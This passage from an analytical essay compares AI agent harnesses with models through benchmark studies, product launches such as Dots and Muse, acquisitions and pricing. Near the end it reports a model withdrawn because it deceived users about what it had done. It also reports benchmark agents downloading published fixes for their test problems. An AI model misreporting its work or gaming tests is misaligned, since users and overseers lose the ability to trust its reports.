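Absorption also depends on a reward, because, as Burkov pointed out, reinforcement learning works only where a developer can score the result. At first that meant mathematics, logic and code, and then factual questions that take several searches to answer. It would be easy to score an invoice agent's comparison of 120 cartons with 100, but much harder to score whether its letter kept an annoyed customer loyal, and the answer might come months later. Burkov advised companies outside the scorable fields to start building their own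 datasets, since improvements in general models would not threaten them there. The trade in training environments has since expanded the range of scorable fields, so his advice may not hold for long.

### Manus, Cursor and shared tools

Manus appeared in the same month as Doria's essay and was a direct challenge to it. It browsed the web and wrote reports, much as Deep Research did, but its developer, the start-up Butterfly Effect, had built it on other companies' models. In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. Meta trains its own models, so it was presumably paying for the harness, the customers and the team. Doria could answer that he had expected something similar, since he thought small expert teams would do the groundwork in a field and then sell themselves to a large developer.

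China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus on national security grounds. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Meta had put up a data firewall and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus warned certain users that it would delete the data they had generated since the day of the sale, and gave them until August 23 to copy it, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Manus is now independent again under its founders and calls itself an "independent agent lab", though *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) describes its ownership as unresolved. For the users who lost data, the separation changed their agent in a way that replacing the model would not have.

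The code editor Cursor at first seemed to support Doria's argument. He wrote that Claude 3.7 worked perfectly in Claude Code while Cursor struggled with it, and that he had seen several heavy users cancel their Cursor subscriptions. But eighteen months later SpaceX, which by then trained its own models through Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor for roughly $60 billion. At the end of November 2026 SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build but kept its agent harness. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) credits that harness with making Cursor popular. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the harness now also runs SpaceX's existing terminal tool, which accepts models from Anthropic and Google as well as several open-weight ones.

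The sale also exposed Cursor's dependence on its suppliers. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, OpenAI proposed to cut off its models on 12 November and withhold new ones until then, saying that Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Hart (2026), in *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*, reported the reply of Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, that OpenAI's models accounted for only 5 percent of Cursor's AI traffic. OpenAI reversed its decision on 2 December, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) says the GPT-6 models will stay. Cursor could withstand the loss of one supplier because it had others. Losing all of them at once would be harder to withstand, and several of them sell coding agents that compete with Cursor.

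Shared protocols have made such substitutions easier. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. It gives tool owners a standard way to describe what their tools do and how to call them. Connecting five agents to 200 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but takes only 205 implementations if each agent and each tool supports the protocol. OpenAI also supports MCP, and since February 2026 its customers have been able to connect Deep Research to any tool that uses it.

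A developer therefore gains little by bundling tools with its model. Contrary Research's *The Case for Specialized AI* goes further and argues that models are becoming interchangeable, so lasting value will lie in specialised systems built into a company's daily work and private data. Contrary is an investor, and its conclusion suits people who fund start-ups. The forty-fold price gap between models suggests that buyers do not find them interchangeable for some work. But 84 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter go through models that are not the state of the art, so cheaper models are evidently good enough for most of the work there.

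### What training cannot move

The examples of absorption so far (searching, planning and shortening a history) are all abilities. A deployed agent also has things that are not abilities, such as a record of last week's dispute or the right to open a customer's account, and it is hard to see how training could put these into the weights.

McAteer lists memory among the things that models may absorb next, which seems right for the skill of remembering but wrong for the contents. A developer can train a model to take better notes, as OpenAI did with compaction, but all of a model's customers share the same weights, so the notes about the missing cartons have to be stored somewhere that belongs to the supplier. A developer could in principle retrain a private copy of the model on each customer's records every night, but it would then have trouble doing what Manus did in August, which was to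 delete everything from certain users after a certain date.

Training a model to respect permissions only makes forbidden actions unlikely. If a model declines a forbidden payment 99.9 percent of the time and has 10,000 opportunities to make one, the company should expect about ten forbidden payments, and perhaps many more if someone is writing emails designed to provoke them. If the harness never gives the agent the credentials to make that payment, there should be none. McAteer writes that a model which absorbs permissions "has dissolved permissions". Tobin otherwise favoured training over scripting, but he said that when a model must not touch a certain database, the rule belongs in logic that humans write.

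Accounts and liability depend even less on what a model learns. A bank can open or close a customer's account regardless of the model's weights, and no training method changes who is liable for a wrong payment.

Doria's side can fairly reply that all software needs records and passwords, and that nobody thinks the password file explains why one product performs better than another. But his essay was mainly about who would capture the value, and these routine parts may matter more there than he allowed. *The best way to define a harness is as a "situated agent"* (2026) observes that one developer can switch from Claude Code to Codex in a moment, while an organisation that has built its policies and its teams' working environments around an agent finds it very hard to leave.

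### The harness that remains

In an August 2026 essay, McAteer accepts nearly all of Doria's mechanism but reaches a different conclusion. He expects models to keep absorbing the parts of the harness that face the computer. He thinks the parts that face people, such as permissions, identity and trust, will stay and form an interface through which the agent uses human attention. For the invoice agent, this interface might set how large a credit the agent can issue on its own, which disputes justify interrupting an accountant, and which can wait until the end of the day. McAteer predicts that every company building agents will ship such settings within a year.

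The way people now work gives this some support. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as the emerging bottleneck in software development, now that agents can run in parallel. OpenAI has also made Deep Research easier to supervise. It had trained the search routine into the model, and in February 2026 it added ways for users to follow progress, interrupt, and restrict searches to trusted sites.

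However, McAteer weakens his claim that no future model will ever absorb the interface to human attention by also expecting that interface to learn from every correction. Knowing when to interrupt someone is a skill that a developer can score by whether the person was glad of the interruption. By McAteer's own account of the cycle, models should absorb that skill too. The company would keep the authority to set the limits, which is less than a whole new layer of software.

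### Selling a model or an agent

Developers now routinely train a model inside the harness they will sell it with. Meta trained its Muse Spark model for its own harness, and *The best way to define a harness* says that other developers do much the same without writing about it. If the two are trained together, one could equally say that the developer has stopped selling models or that the harness has become part of the model.

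Models and harnesses are less tightly paired than either description suggests. *Agent Harness Engineering* notes that training couples a model to its harness, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored far lower in Claude Code than in a custom harness on a test of command-line work. Joint training also covers only the developer's own harness. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* distinguishes the builder's harness from an outer one that customers add, with checks and conventions for their own systems. The developer usually hasn't seen this outer harness and can't train on it.

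One practical test of whether a company's product is the model or the agent is what customers lose when they take the model elsewhere. Those who used Claude 3.7 in Cursor in early 2025 apparently lost a good deal, so for them Anthropic's real product was the agent. Those who ran Opus 4.6 in a better harness gained from the move, so they were buying a model. OpenAI's o3-deep-research falls between the two. OpenRouter lists it as a model and charges for it by the token, but it always uses a web search tool, which costs extra.

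## 2026: how much of an agent's performance comes from the model

Most early comparisons of harnesses on a fixed model came from teams testing their own harness against older ones. During 2026, several groups instead ran grids, testing every model in every harness on the same tasks. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same agent. In another, changing the harness had several times the effect of changing the model.

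### One model in seven harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks based on everyday computer work, such as recovering a certificate or handling a product recall. A program checks each part of what the agent delivers and gives partial credit, for a score out of 100. Ten models attempted the 274 general tasks in seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenCode and Goose.

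For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, the small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points. Stronger models tended to vary less, though not consistently. The three GPT-5.6 models had gaps of only 5.0 to 6.6 points, but Kimi K3, which is far stronger than Qwen3.8-27B, had the gap of 9.5. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks across several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8 percent in Codex, while the weaker GLM-5.1 varied by no more than one point across four harnesses.

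Changing the model matters more, though not overwhelmingly. Within OpenCode, the ten models in *Harness-Bench* span almost 12 points.

People often quote a much larger figure from the same project, a 23.8-point spread between harnesses. This is the difference between the average scores of Nanobot (76.2) and OpenClaw (52.4) in an earlier version with 106 tasks, six harnesses and eight models. Scores in that version also included another model's rating of how the agent had worked. In the current version, OpenClaw beats Nanobot with nine of the ten models. Harness rankings evidently don't last long, though it is hard to say what reversed this one because the tasks, models and scoring all changed.

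### The rerun as a control

Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so chance accounts for part of every gap. An unchanged agent's scores over ten runs of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench, had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If scores on everyday tasks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points too, the best and worst of seven identical harnesses would differ by about 4 points by chance. Chance could therefore explain most of a 5-point gap but little of a 39-point one.

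In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a single command-line tool. They counted how many tasks switched between pass and fail when they reran the same agent, changed the harness or changed the model. On the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun switched the result on a median of 13 percent of tasks, or about six. Changing the harness also switched 13 percent, and changing the model switched 26 percent.

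The flips between harnesses also looked random. If a harness were better at certain tasks, it should win the same ones in a second run. With the two Qwen models, pairs of harnesses disagreed in both runs on 12 tasks. The same harness won both times on five of them, and the winner changed on the other seven. When the two models were compared inside one harness, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 such tasks. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the flip rates.

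No harness led consistently. Each came first with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied on the seventh. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode, so Anthropic's own harness gave it no visible advantage over mini-SWE-agent, which has only one tool.

The harnesses may still differ in quality, because with 45 tasks Liu and Han had only about a 50% chance of detecting a 13-point difference. They therefore ran four of the models on another 445 problems, where they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses on these problems ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. Smaller differences could still exist, but a single run can't establish them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three harnesses in its first run on these problems, but in its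 second run two of the harnesses differed by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant taken alone.

The harnesses differed more clearly in cost than in success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But each solved task cost 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the harnesses' costs per task were within 10 percent of each other.

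Harnesses differ in cost partly because of the text they send with every step. Instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a light harness can still be expensive if the model takes more steps in it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because the history grows with each step, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite being the lightest harness. A company choosing a harness for its invoice agent may therefore see a change in its bill before it sees any change in the number of disputes resolved.

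### Changing the model instead

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects long professional tasks from more than 250 experts in 55 fields. Liu and Han report that scores on it differed by up to 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, and by up to 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness.

The comparison slightly favours the model, since twelve scores will usually spread further than five. If both sets varied equally and followed a bell curve, the range of the twelve would be about 1.4 times the range of the five. The actual ratio is 3.4, so the number of models doesn't explain most of the difference. But nearly all the results come from single runs, so some of the 4.9 points may be variation between runs.

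Ranges also leave out every score between the best and the worst. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) instead accounts for all the variation in scores. The study ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance, the harness for 12 percent, and differences between repeated runs for 18 percent. The remaining 12 percent came from some models doing better or worse in certain harnesses than the averages would predict.

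### Pairs that do not add up

This last component is called the interaction, and it can be calculated for any pair. If *y* is the score of model *m* in harness *h*, the interaction residual is

*r*(*m*, *h*) = *y*(*m*, *h*) − mean of *m* − mean of *h* + grand mean

The mean of *m* is the model's average score across the harnesses, the mean of *h* is the harness's average score across the models, and the grand mean is the average of all the scores. The residual is zero when the effects of the model and the harness simply add. Four scores from *Harness-Bench* show a case where it isn't zero.

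| | OpenCode | Goose | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.03 | 71.51 | 71.27 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.10 | 25.91 | 45.51 |
| Harness mean | 68.07 | 48.71 | 58.39 |

For Qwen in Goose, the residual is 25.91 − 45.51 − 48.71 + 58.39, or −9.9. Based on the averages alone, the expected score is about 36, and the actual score is about ten points lower. With only two models and two harnesses, the other residuals must be the same size. They are +9.9 for Sol in Goose and Qwen in OpenCode, and −9.9 for Sol in OpenCode.

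Sol's residual in OpenCode is negative only because Qwen's collapse in Goose lowers Goose's average, which makes OpenCode look like a much better harness for Sol than it is. A large residual therefore shows that the averages are misleading, but finding out why requires looking at the runs. The results also depend on which models are compared. With GPT-5.6 Terra in place of Qwen, the residuals shrink to about half a point and Goose becomes the slightly better harness.

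Yao and colleagues examined the runs and found that in 261 of its attempts in Goose, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, 68 of them to a tool for reading files. OpenCode has such a tool, but in Goose the model has to read text files through the command line, which other models did without being told. These calls affected only 33 tasks, so they can't explain the whole gap. Qwen also tended to stop early in Goose, after about 8 requests to the model compared with 16 in OpenCode, and in some tasks it made the right decisions but never wrote the required files.

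An interaction this large can occur even when neither model is weak. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In a harness called OpenHands, Claude solved 57.1 percent and GPT 49.2 percent. In PI, a leaner harness, Claude solved 30.2 percent and GPT 60.3 percent. The four residuals are each 9.5 points in size, almost the same as for Sol and Qwen, and here the ranking of the two models reverses. A buyer comparing them would have chosen a different model depending on which harness the test used.

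The cause can be a small detail. PI's command line has no default time limit, so 34 runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck waiting for a final command that never finished. GPT set its own time limits on most commands. OpenHands ends a run after the same action fails several times, which stopped 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit without the text to insert. In the failures that Li and colleagues examined closely, models themselves initiated 180 of 192 responses to errors. They could usually fix an error if the harness reported it in a form they could use.

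Liu and Han also found such pairs. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, probably because it does not prompt a model to continue when an answer hits the length limit. But OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set.

Models don't always do best in the harness their developer sells, though training the two together might be expected to help. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude did best in its developer's harness on two of three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in Codex. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared such harnesses with Inspect, a general harness for testing. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in DeepSeek's own harness than in Inspect, GLM scored 6.8 points lower in the one associated with it, and three other model families showed no clear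 difference.

Training can nevertheless make a model depend on a particular harness. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four open models that other developers had tuned for coding agents, two of them on recorded runs from OpenHands. One scored 49.7 percent in OpenHands but 20.4 percent in mini-SWE-agent, a drop of 29 points, while its untuned base model dropped only 11. Another tuned model scored 8.4 percent in OpenCode, which could not read the format of its tool calls, down from 18.4 percent before tuning.

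So absorption can move a harness's habits into the weights along with its skills. Thangarajah and colleagues think much of the problem comes from how each harness divides up the work and when it switches from exploring to acting. They trained a model on 576 successful runs from one harness, all of which included an explicit plan, and the model then improved in several other harnesses. This suggests that better training can make a model less dependent on the harness it was trained with.

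### The demand that every score name its harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model, at least among leading models of similar ability. The paper's reason is that a model receives only what the harness puts into its prompt, and gets no information about an error unless the harness reports it. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but the harness determines what happens after one.

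They tested this with three models on 100 coding tasks, using three harnesses of their own. The simplest could not shorten the history, retry failed calls or check the work. The fullest could do all of this and also return to an earlier state. Moving from the simplest harness to the fullest raised each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times that across models.

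That ratio depends as much on the study's design as on the agents. The researchers chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and built harnesses to differ in quality, and they don't claim that the ratio is universal. In *MedicalHarness*, where the five models were not chosen for being equally good, variance across harnesses was only 0.18 to 0.64 times variance across models, depending on the kind of task. It is also hard to check whether models have similar ability because, as Zhang and colleagues concede, the leaderboards used to judge this also mix the effects of models and harnesses.

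Their practical proposal makes sense even if the harness matters less than the model. They want every published score to come with a "harness card" listing the tools, the limits on time and steps, how history and memory are handled, the checks on the agent's work, its permissions and the points where a human must approve. A reader could then at least see whether two scores came from the same setup. They also ask researchers who compare models either to use one specified harness for all of them or to vary the harness deliberately.

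*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well leaderboard rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete agents, each a fixed model in a fixed harness, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, because the leaderboards had tried each model in too few harnesses. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose an agent even if it is a poor guide to which model is best.

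In extreme cases, a test may hardly measure the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable database. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer. Agents using Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty, since invented records could earn as much as real ones. When the researchers left the decisions to the models and checked the records against the truth, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. Changing the model can't make much difference if ordinary code already does all the difficult work.

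### Why the studies seem to disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to compare.

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Runs per pair | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Ten, from small to leading | Seven existing ones | One | The model for most; the pairing for Qwen |
| Liu and Han | Seven, from small to leading | Three existing ones | One to three | The model |
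| Wang and colleagues | Five open-weight | Five existing ones | Three | The model |
| Li and colleagues | Five large | Four general, two from model developers | One | The pairing |
| Zhang and colleagues (position paper) | Three of similar ability | Three, from minimal to full | Two | The harness |

Including a weak model in a comparison widens the differences between models, just as including a deliberately stripped-down harness widens the differences between harnesses. Existing harnesses have already survived some competition, and they all run commands and return the results, so a capable model can usually work adequately in any of them. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, or replaced the whole program with a release from a year earlier, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the hard set.

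How much the harness matters also depends on the task. Agents repairing a software project mostly need to read files, edit them and run tests, all of which a single command-line tool can do. Terminal-Bench 4 allows up to eight hours for a task, which gives commands more chances to hang. In *MedicalHarness*, the share of variance due to the harness and its interaction with the model rose to 40 percent on questions about long patient histories, which do not fit into one context window. The best pairing of harness and model also differed by field in the newer *SciWorkBench* (2026), where Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol led in biology, Claude Code with Opus 5 in chemistry and materials, and Claude Code with a Qwen model in physics.

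Some of the reported differences between harnesses come from runs that failed to finish. With one Qwen model, the ZeroClaw harness ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. For most pairs of model and task type that Wang and colleagues checked, harnesses differed by 2 to 6 points on questions that all of them had answered, while the share of questions they answered at all differed by as much as 54 points. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded finishing a run and solving the task separately in 52,168 runs, and found that the harness in which a model finished most reliably was not always the one in which it solved the most tasks. An average score counts a missing answer the same as a wrong one, although a user can often deal with a missing answer by running the agent again.

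The way a harness is connected to a benchmark can also distort its score. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. Public leaderboards have this problem too, since submitters choose their own settings. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent and harness design, analyses one such leaderboard, where GPT-5 scores range from 33.9 percent in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6 percent in Codex. Some of that gap may come from how submitters set up the agents.

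Together, these studies suggest that the model affects performance more than the harness does when model quality varies and all the harnesses work. They give little support to the idea that a vendor's harness reliably adds several points. But a bad pairing of model and harness can lower scores by more than a better model would raise them, and averages over many models don't show this drop.

### What the benchmarks leave out

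Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that begin in a clean environment and end within hours. Deployed agents face problems that these tests barely measure, and the harness has to handle several of them.

The earlier version of *Harness-Bench* gave each harness the minimum permissions needed for the tasks. Every harness got a perfect average score on security, so the scores did not distinguish strict harnesses from lax ones. An invoice agent limited to issuing credits of £50 would do as well on the same correct invoices as one that could issue credits of any size. The difference would appear only when an agent made a mistake or read a fraudulent email.

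Web access can determine whether a test measures anything. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that in 71 percent of their attempts, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix for the problem they were supposed to solve. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network, which was sensible for a test of skill. But a company might be happy for its agent to look up a known fix, and then the harness's network rules would contribute to the agent's performance.

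These tests barely measure memory over months. Li and colleagues added no memory beyond each harness's defaults and switched off long-term memory in one harness so that every task started afresh. The medical questions come closer because they draw on records of 70 to 100 conversations, but the agent receives those records as files. It did not have to decide months earlier what to write down, or notice later that one of its notes had become wrong. The harness seems likely to matter most when an agent has to do these things, since its share was larger on long records.

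The tests do cover recovery from small errors. In a sample of runs that Yao and colleagues analysed, agents recovered from about 90 percent of tool errors, and 403 of 1,400 perfect results came from runs that contained an error. But these errors happened in a sandbox that the researchers deleted afterwards, and rewriting a faulty file is much easier than recovering money from a customer who was credited twice. Mistakes that agents don't notice are a separate problem. Li and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures came at the end, when an agent took its own check as proof that the work was done.

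The harness does not necessarily matter more in real use than in benchmarks, because an agent also has to judge when a rule applies and when to ask for help, and these judgements depend heavily on the model. In the compliance tests by Kang, Hsu and colleagues, changing the model sometimes altered an agent's decisions even though its instructions and memory stayed the same. A fair test would keep several agents at work for months with limited permissions, change the model in some and the harness in others, and measure the harm from their mistakes as well as the number of tasks they completed.

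## 2026: agents sold as products in their own right

The benchmark studies compare pairings of model and harness that many customers never see. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT for its personal agent gets a model, a harness and a cloud computer for one monthly price, and OpenAI picks the model. Products like this reached the general public in 2026. Businesses had already been buying narrower ones, on terms that vary considerably in who pays when the agent fails.

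### From OpenClaw to Muse and Dots

A personal agent runs continuously for one user and has access to that person's accounts. The program that made the idea popular was free and open source. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it in November 2025 as Warelay, and it went through three more names in about two months before settling on OpenClaw. Users ran it on their own machines, gave it instructions through a messaging app and connected it to a language model of their choice. They wanted the agent, but what they mostly paid for was the model's tokens, so OpenClaw is awkward evidence for the view that customers now buy agents.

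Large companies then began selling the whole package. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as the first personal agent "built for everyone", which is fair in that users don't have to install a server. Six weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). Meta can advertise Muse to Facebook and Instagram users, and opening an account takes little effort, so the figure is better evidence that people are curious about Muse than that they use it regularly.

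OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September. At first, individuals needed a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Dots use a lot of computing power and that a small release would show how people used them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan at no extra charge. Samir Ahmed, who led the work, attributed this to models that now need fewer tokens for the same task.

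### How a personal agent works

A personal agent runs the same loop as the invoice agent, and most of the difference is in the harness. The agent keeps its access to the user's accounts from day to day, remembers earlier work, and can start a task without a message from the user.

*OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that each Dot works on its own cloud computer, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is shut. The user can open that computer at any time to see what the Dot is doing, and plugins connect the Dot to more than 4,000 apps. Muse has a similar design. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each user gets an isolated virtual machine that holds both the agent and the user's data, so that one person's agent cannot reach another's.

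A Dot remembers what its user has told it, so the user does not have to explain everything again. Someone who has given it the budget and dates for a holiday can leave it to continue the research. It uses the same memory and plugins whether the user sends a question by text message or types it into the ChatGPT app.

Agents are riskier when they act unprompted, and both companies handle this by separating reading from writing. When a Dot has no task, it looks through the user's apps for ways to help, but with read-only access. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Any action by a Dot that could affect an account or share information must first pass an automatic check, and a separate monitoring system can stop the agent. In Muse, a system called Sentinel sits between the agent and the internet,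 issues permissions that expire, and asks the user to approve consequential actions. Meta also stores passwords and card details where Muse cannot access them.

Training cannot supply controls like these, but some of the promises around them depend on the company alone. Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse out of its advertising systems. Constantin points out that this is a policy, not something the system enforces, at least until the company ships a promised version in which Meta cannot see into the user's workspace.

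Early reviews are favourable about the idea but mixed about the execution. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology publication Every, wrote in *Vibe Check* (2026) that his Dot had become his main way of using ChatGPT. When he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time clashed with an unread meeting request. But it also dropped messages and often had trouble with permissions, and there was confusion over which computer it should be working on. He advised most readers to wait a week or two. Ortiz, who had rarely found an agent useful, changed her mind after her Dot began sending her unsolicited observations. Both reviewers are technology journalists with crowded inboxes, so an agent that sorts messages will look better to them than to someone who gets few emails.

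### What an upgrade changes

Dots began on a model called GPT-6 Astra. *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra and let the service choose between models, sometimes switching partway through a task. The user's Dot kept its name, memory and connected apps. It remained the same agent by Zhao and Zhao's proposed standard, which treats the model as replaceable.

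Its manner may have changed. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI recommended Terra partly for its more pleasant personality, so the company evidently expected users to notice the difference. The compliance tests by Kang, Hsu and colleagues suggest that an agent's decisions may change along with its tone.

On the eve of launching Dots, OpenAI announced that it had abandoned another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Altman and other executives then worked to assure people that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better behaved. Users had good reason to care which model was reading their email, even though Dots would have had the same permissions and memory with either one.

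A customer therefore keeps the same agent even if the seller replaces the model inside it overnight. But the new model can change how far the agent should be trusted with the access it already has.

### Four ways to charge for an agent

Business agents raise the question of payment more sharply, because companies run them thousands of times a month. Sellers charge on four main bases.

The oldest pricing unit is the token. Anthropic charges its ordinary token rates for hosted agents, plus a small hourly fee. Microsoft charges for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, by the seat, a fixed monthly amount for each employee who may use it. A seller can also charge for the agent itself, either a flat fee or, as Alibaba Cloud does, an hourly rate while it runs. Or a seller can charge only for completed tasks. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, introduced its agent Fin in 2023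 at $0.99 for each conversation it resolved.

Many real prices fall between these. ServiceNow's packs work out at about 24 pence an assist if the customer uses them all. At the price Salesforce announced in May 2025, $500 for 100,000 credits, a standard action used 20 credits and so cost 10 cents. A dispute that took six actions would cost 60 cents whether or not the agent settled it. OpenAI made its shared workplace agents free until 6 May 2026 and planned to charge in credits after that, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT workspace agents in preview, free until May 6*. Its later agent for office work, ChatGPT Work, draws on a usage pool that it shares with Codex and other agents. The Decoder reports that the amount a task uses depends on its size, its complexity and the model the customer selects.

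To see who bears the cost of failure, suppose the supplier with the invoice agent has 1,000 disputes a month and receives offers from four sellers. The first charges $1 in tokens for each attempt, the second $50 for each of the supplier's 20 accountants, the third a flat $1,000 for the agent, and the fourth $1 for each resolved dispute. Each attempt costs the seller 50 cents to run. In a month when the agent resolves every dispute on the first attempt, the supplier pays $1,000 under any of the offers, and the seller keeps $500.

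In a worse month, the agent resolves 800 disputes on the first attempt, retries the other 200, resolves 100 of those, and hands the last 100 to an accountant. It has made 1,200 attempts and resolved 900 disputes.

| Basis of charge | Customer pays | Price per resolved dispute | Seller keeps | Change for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | $1,200 | $1.33 | $600 | +$100 |
| Seat | $1,000 | $1.11 | $400 | −$100 |
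| Agent | $1,000 | $1.11 | $400 | −$100 |
| Completed task | $900 | $1.00 | $300 | −$200 |

The more often an agent fails, the more a seller earns by charging for tokens and the less it earns by charging for completed tasks. If an agent retries until it succeeds, with probability *p* each time, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. A customer who pays $1 for the tokens in each attempt then pays 1/*p* dollars per resolved dispute. If the seller instead charges $1 per resolved dispute and each attempt costs it $0.50, it keeps 1 − 0.5/*p* dollars and loses money once *p* falls below one half. Charging by the task therefore makes commercial sense only for jobs the agent usually gets right, and a seller may well refuse harder ones.

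The seat price and the flat fee look the same in the table, but they diverge if the agent does well. If the supplier finds it needs only ten accountants, its bill under the seat price falls by half, even though the agent is doing as much work as before. A company that sells seats therefore has an obvious reason to look for another way to charge once its software starts to replace the people who use it.

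None of the four sellers covers the larger losses. If an accountant earning $40 an hour spends 15 minutes on each of the 100 disputes the agent handed over, the supplier pays another $1,000, as much as the agent cost. If nine of the 900 "resolved" disputes also ended in a wrong credit of $200, the supplier loses $1,800 more, and all four sellers would still count those nine as successes.

A price per result depends heavily on who decides what counts as a result. Under Intercom's terms for Fin, a conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for anything more. The business therefore also paid when a customer gave up and left.

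Personal agents shift the risk again, because under a flat $20 subscription OpenAI pays for a Dot's repeated attempts until the user reaches a limit. OpenAI therefore gains directly when a new model does the same work with fewer tokens. Where a customer has a fixed allowance, some of that gain goes to the customer instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises that users will get more done within their limits.

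Meta has a more unusual plan for Muse, which has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Zuckerberg has said Meta will fund it by taking a cut of transactions. This resembles payment for a completed task, except that only purchases count. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a television has dropped by $300 since the user bought it, and requests a refund under the shop's price-match policy. A company that funds its agent from transactions would earn nothing for that, or for advising someone not to buy the television.

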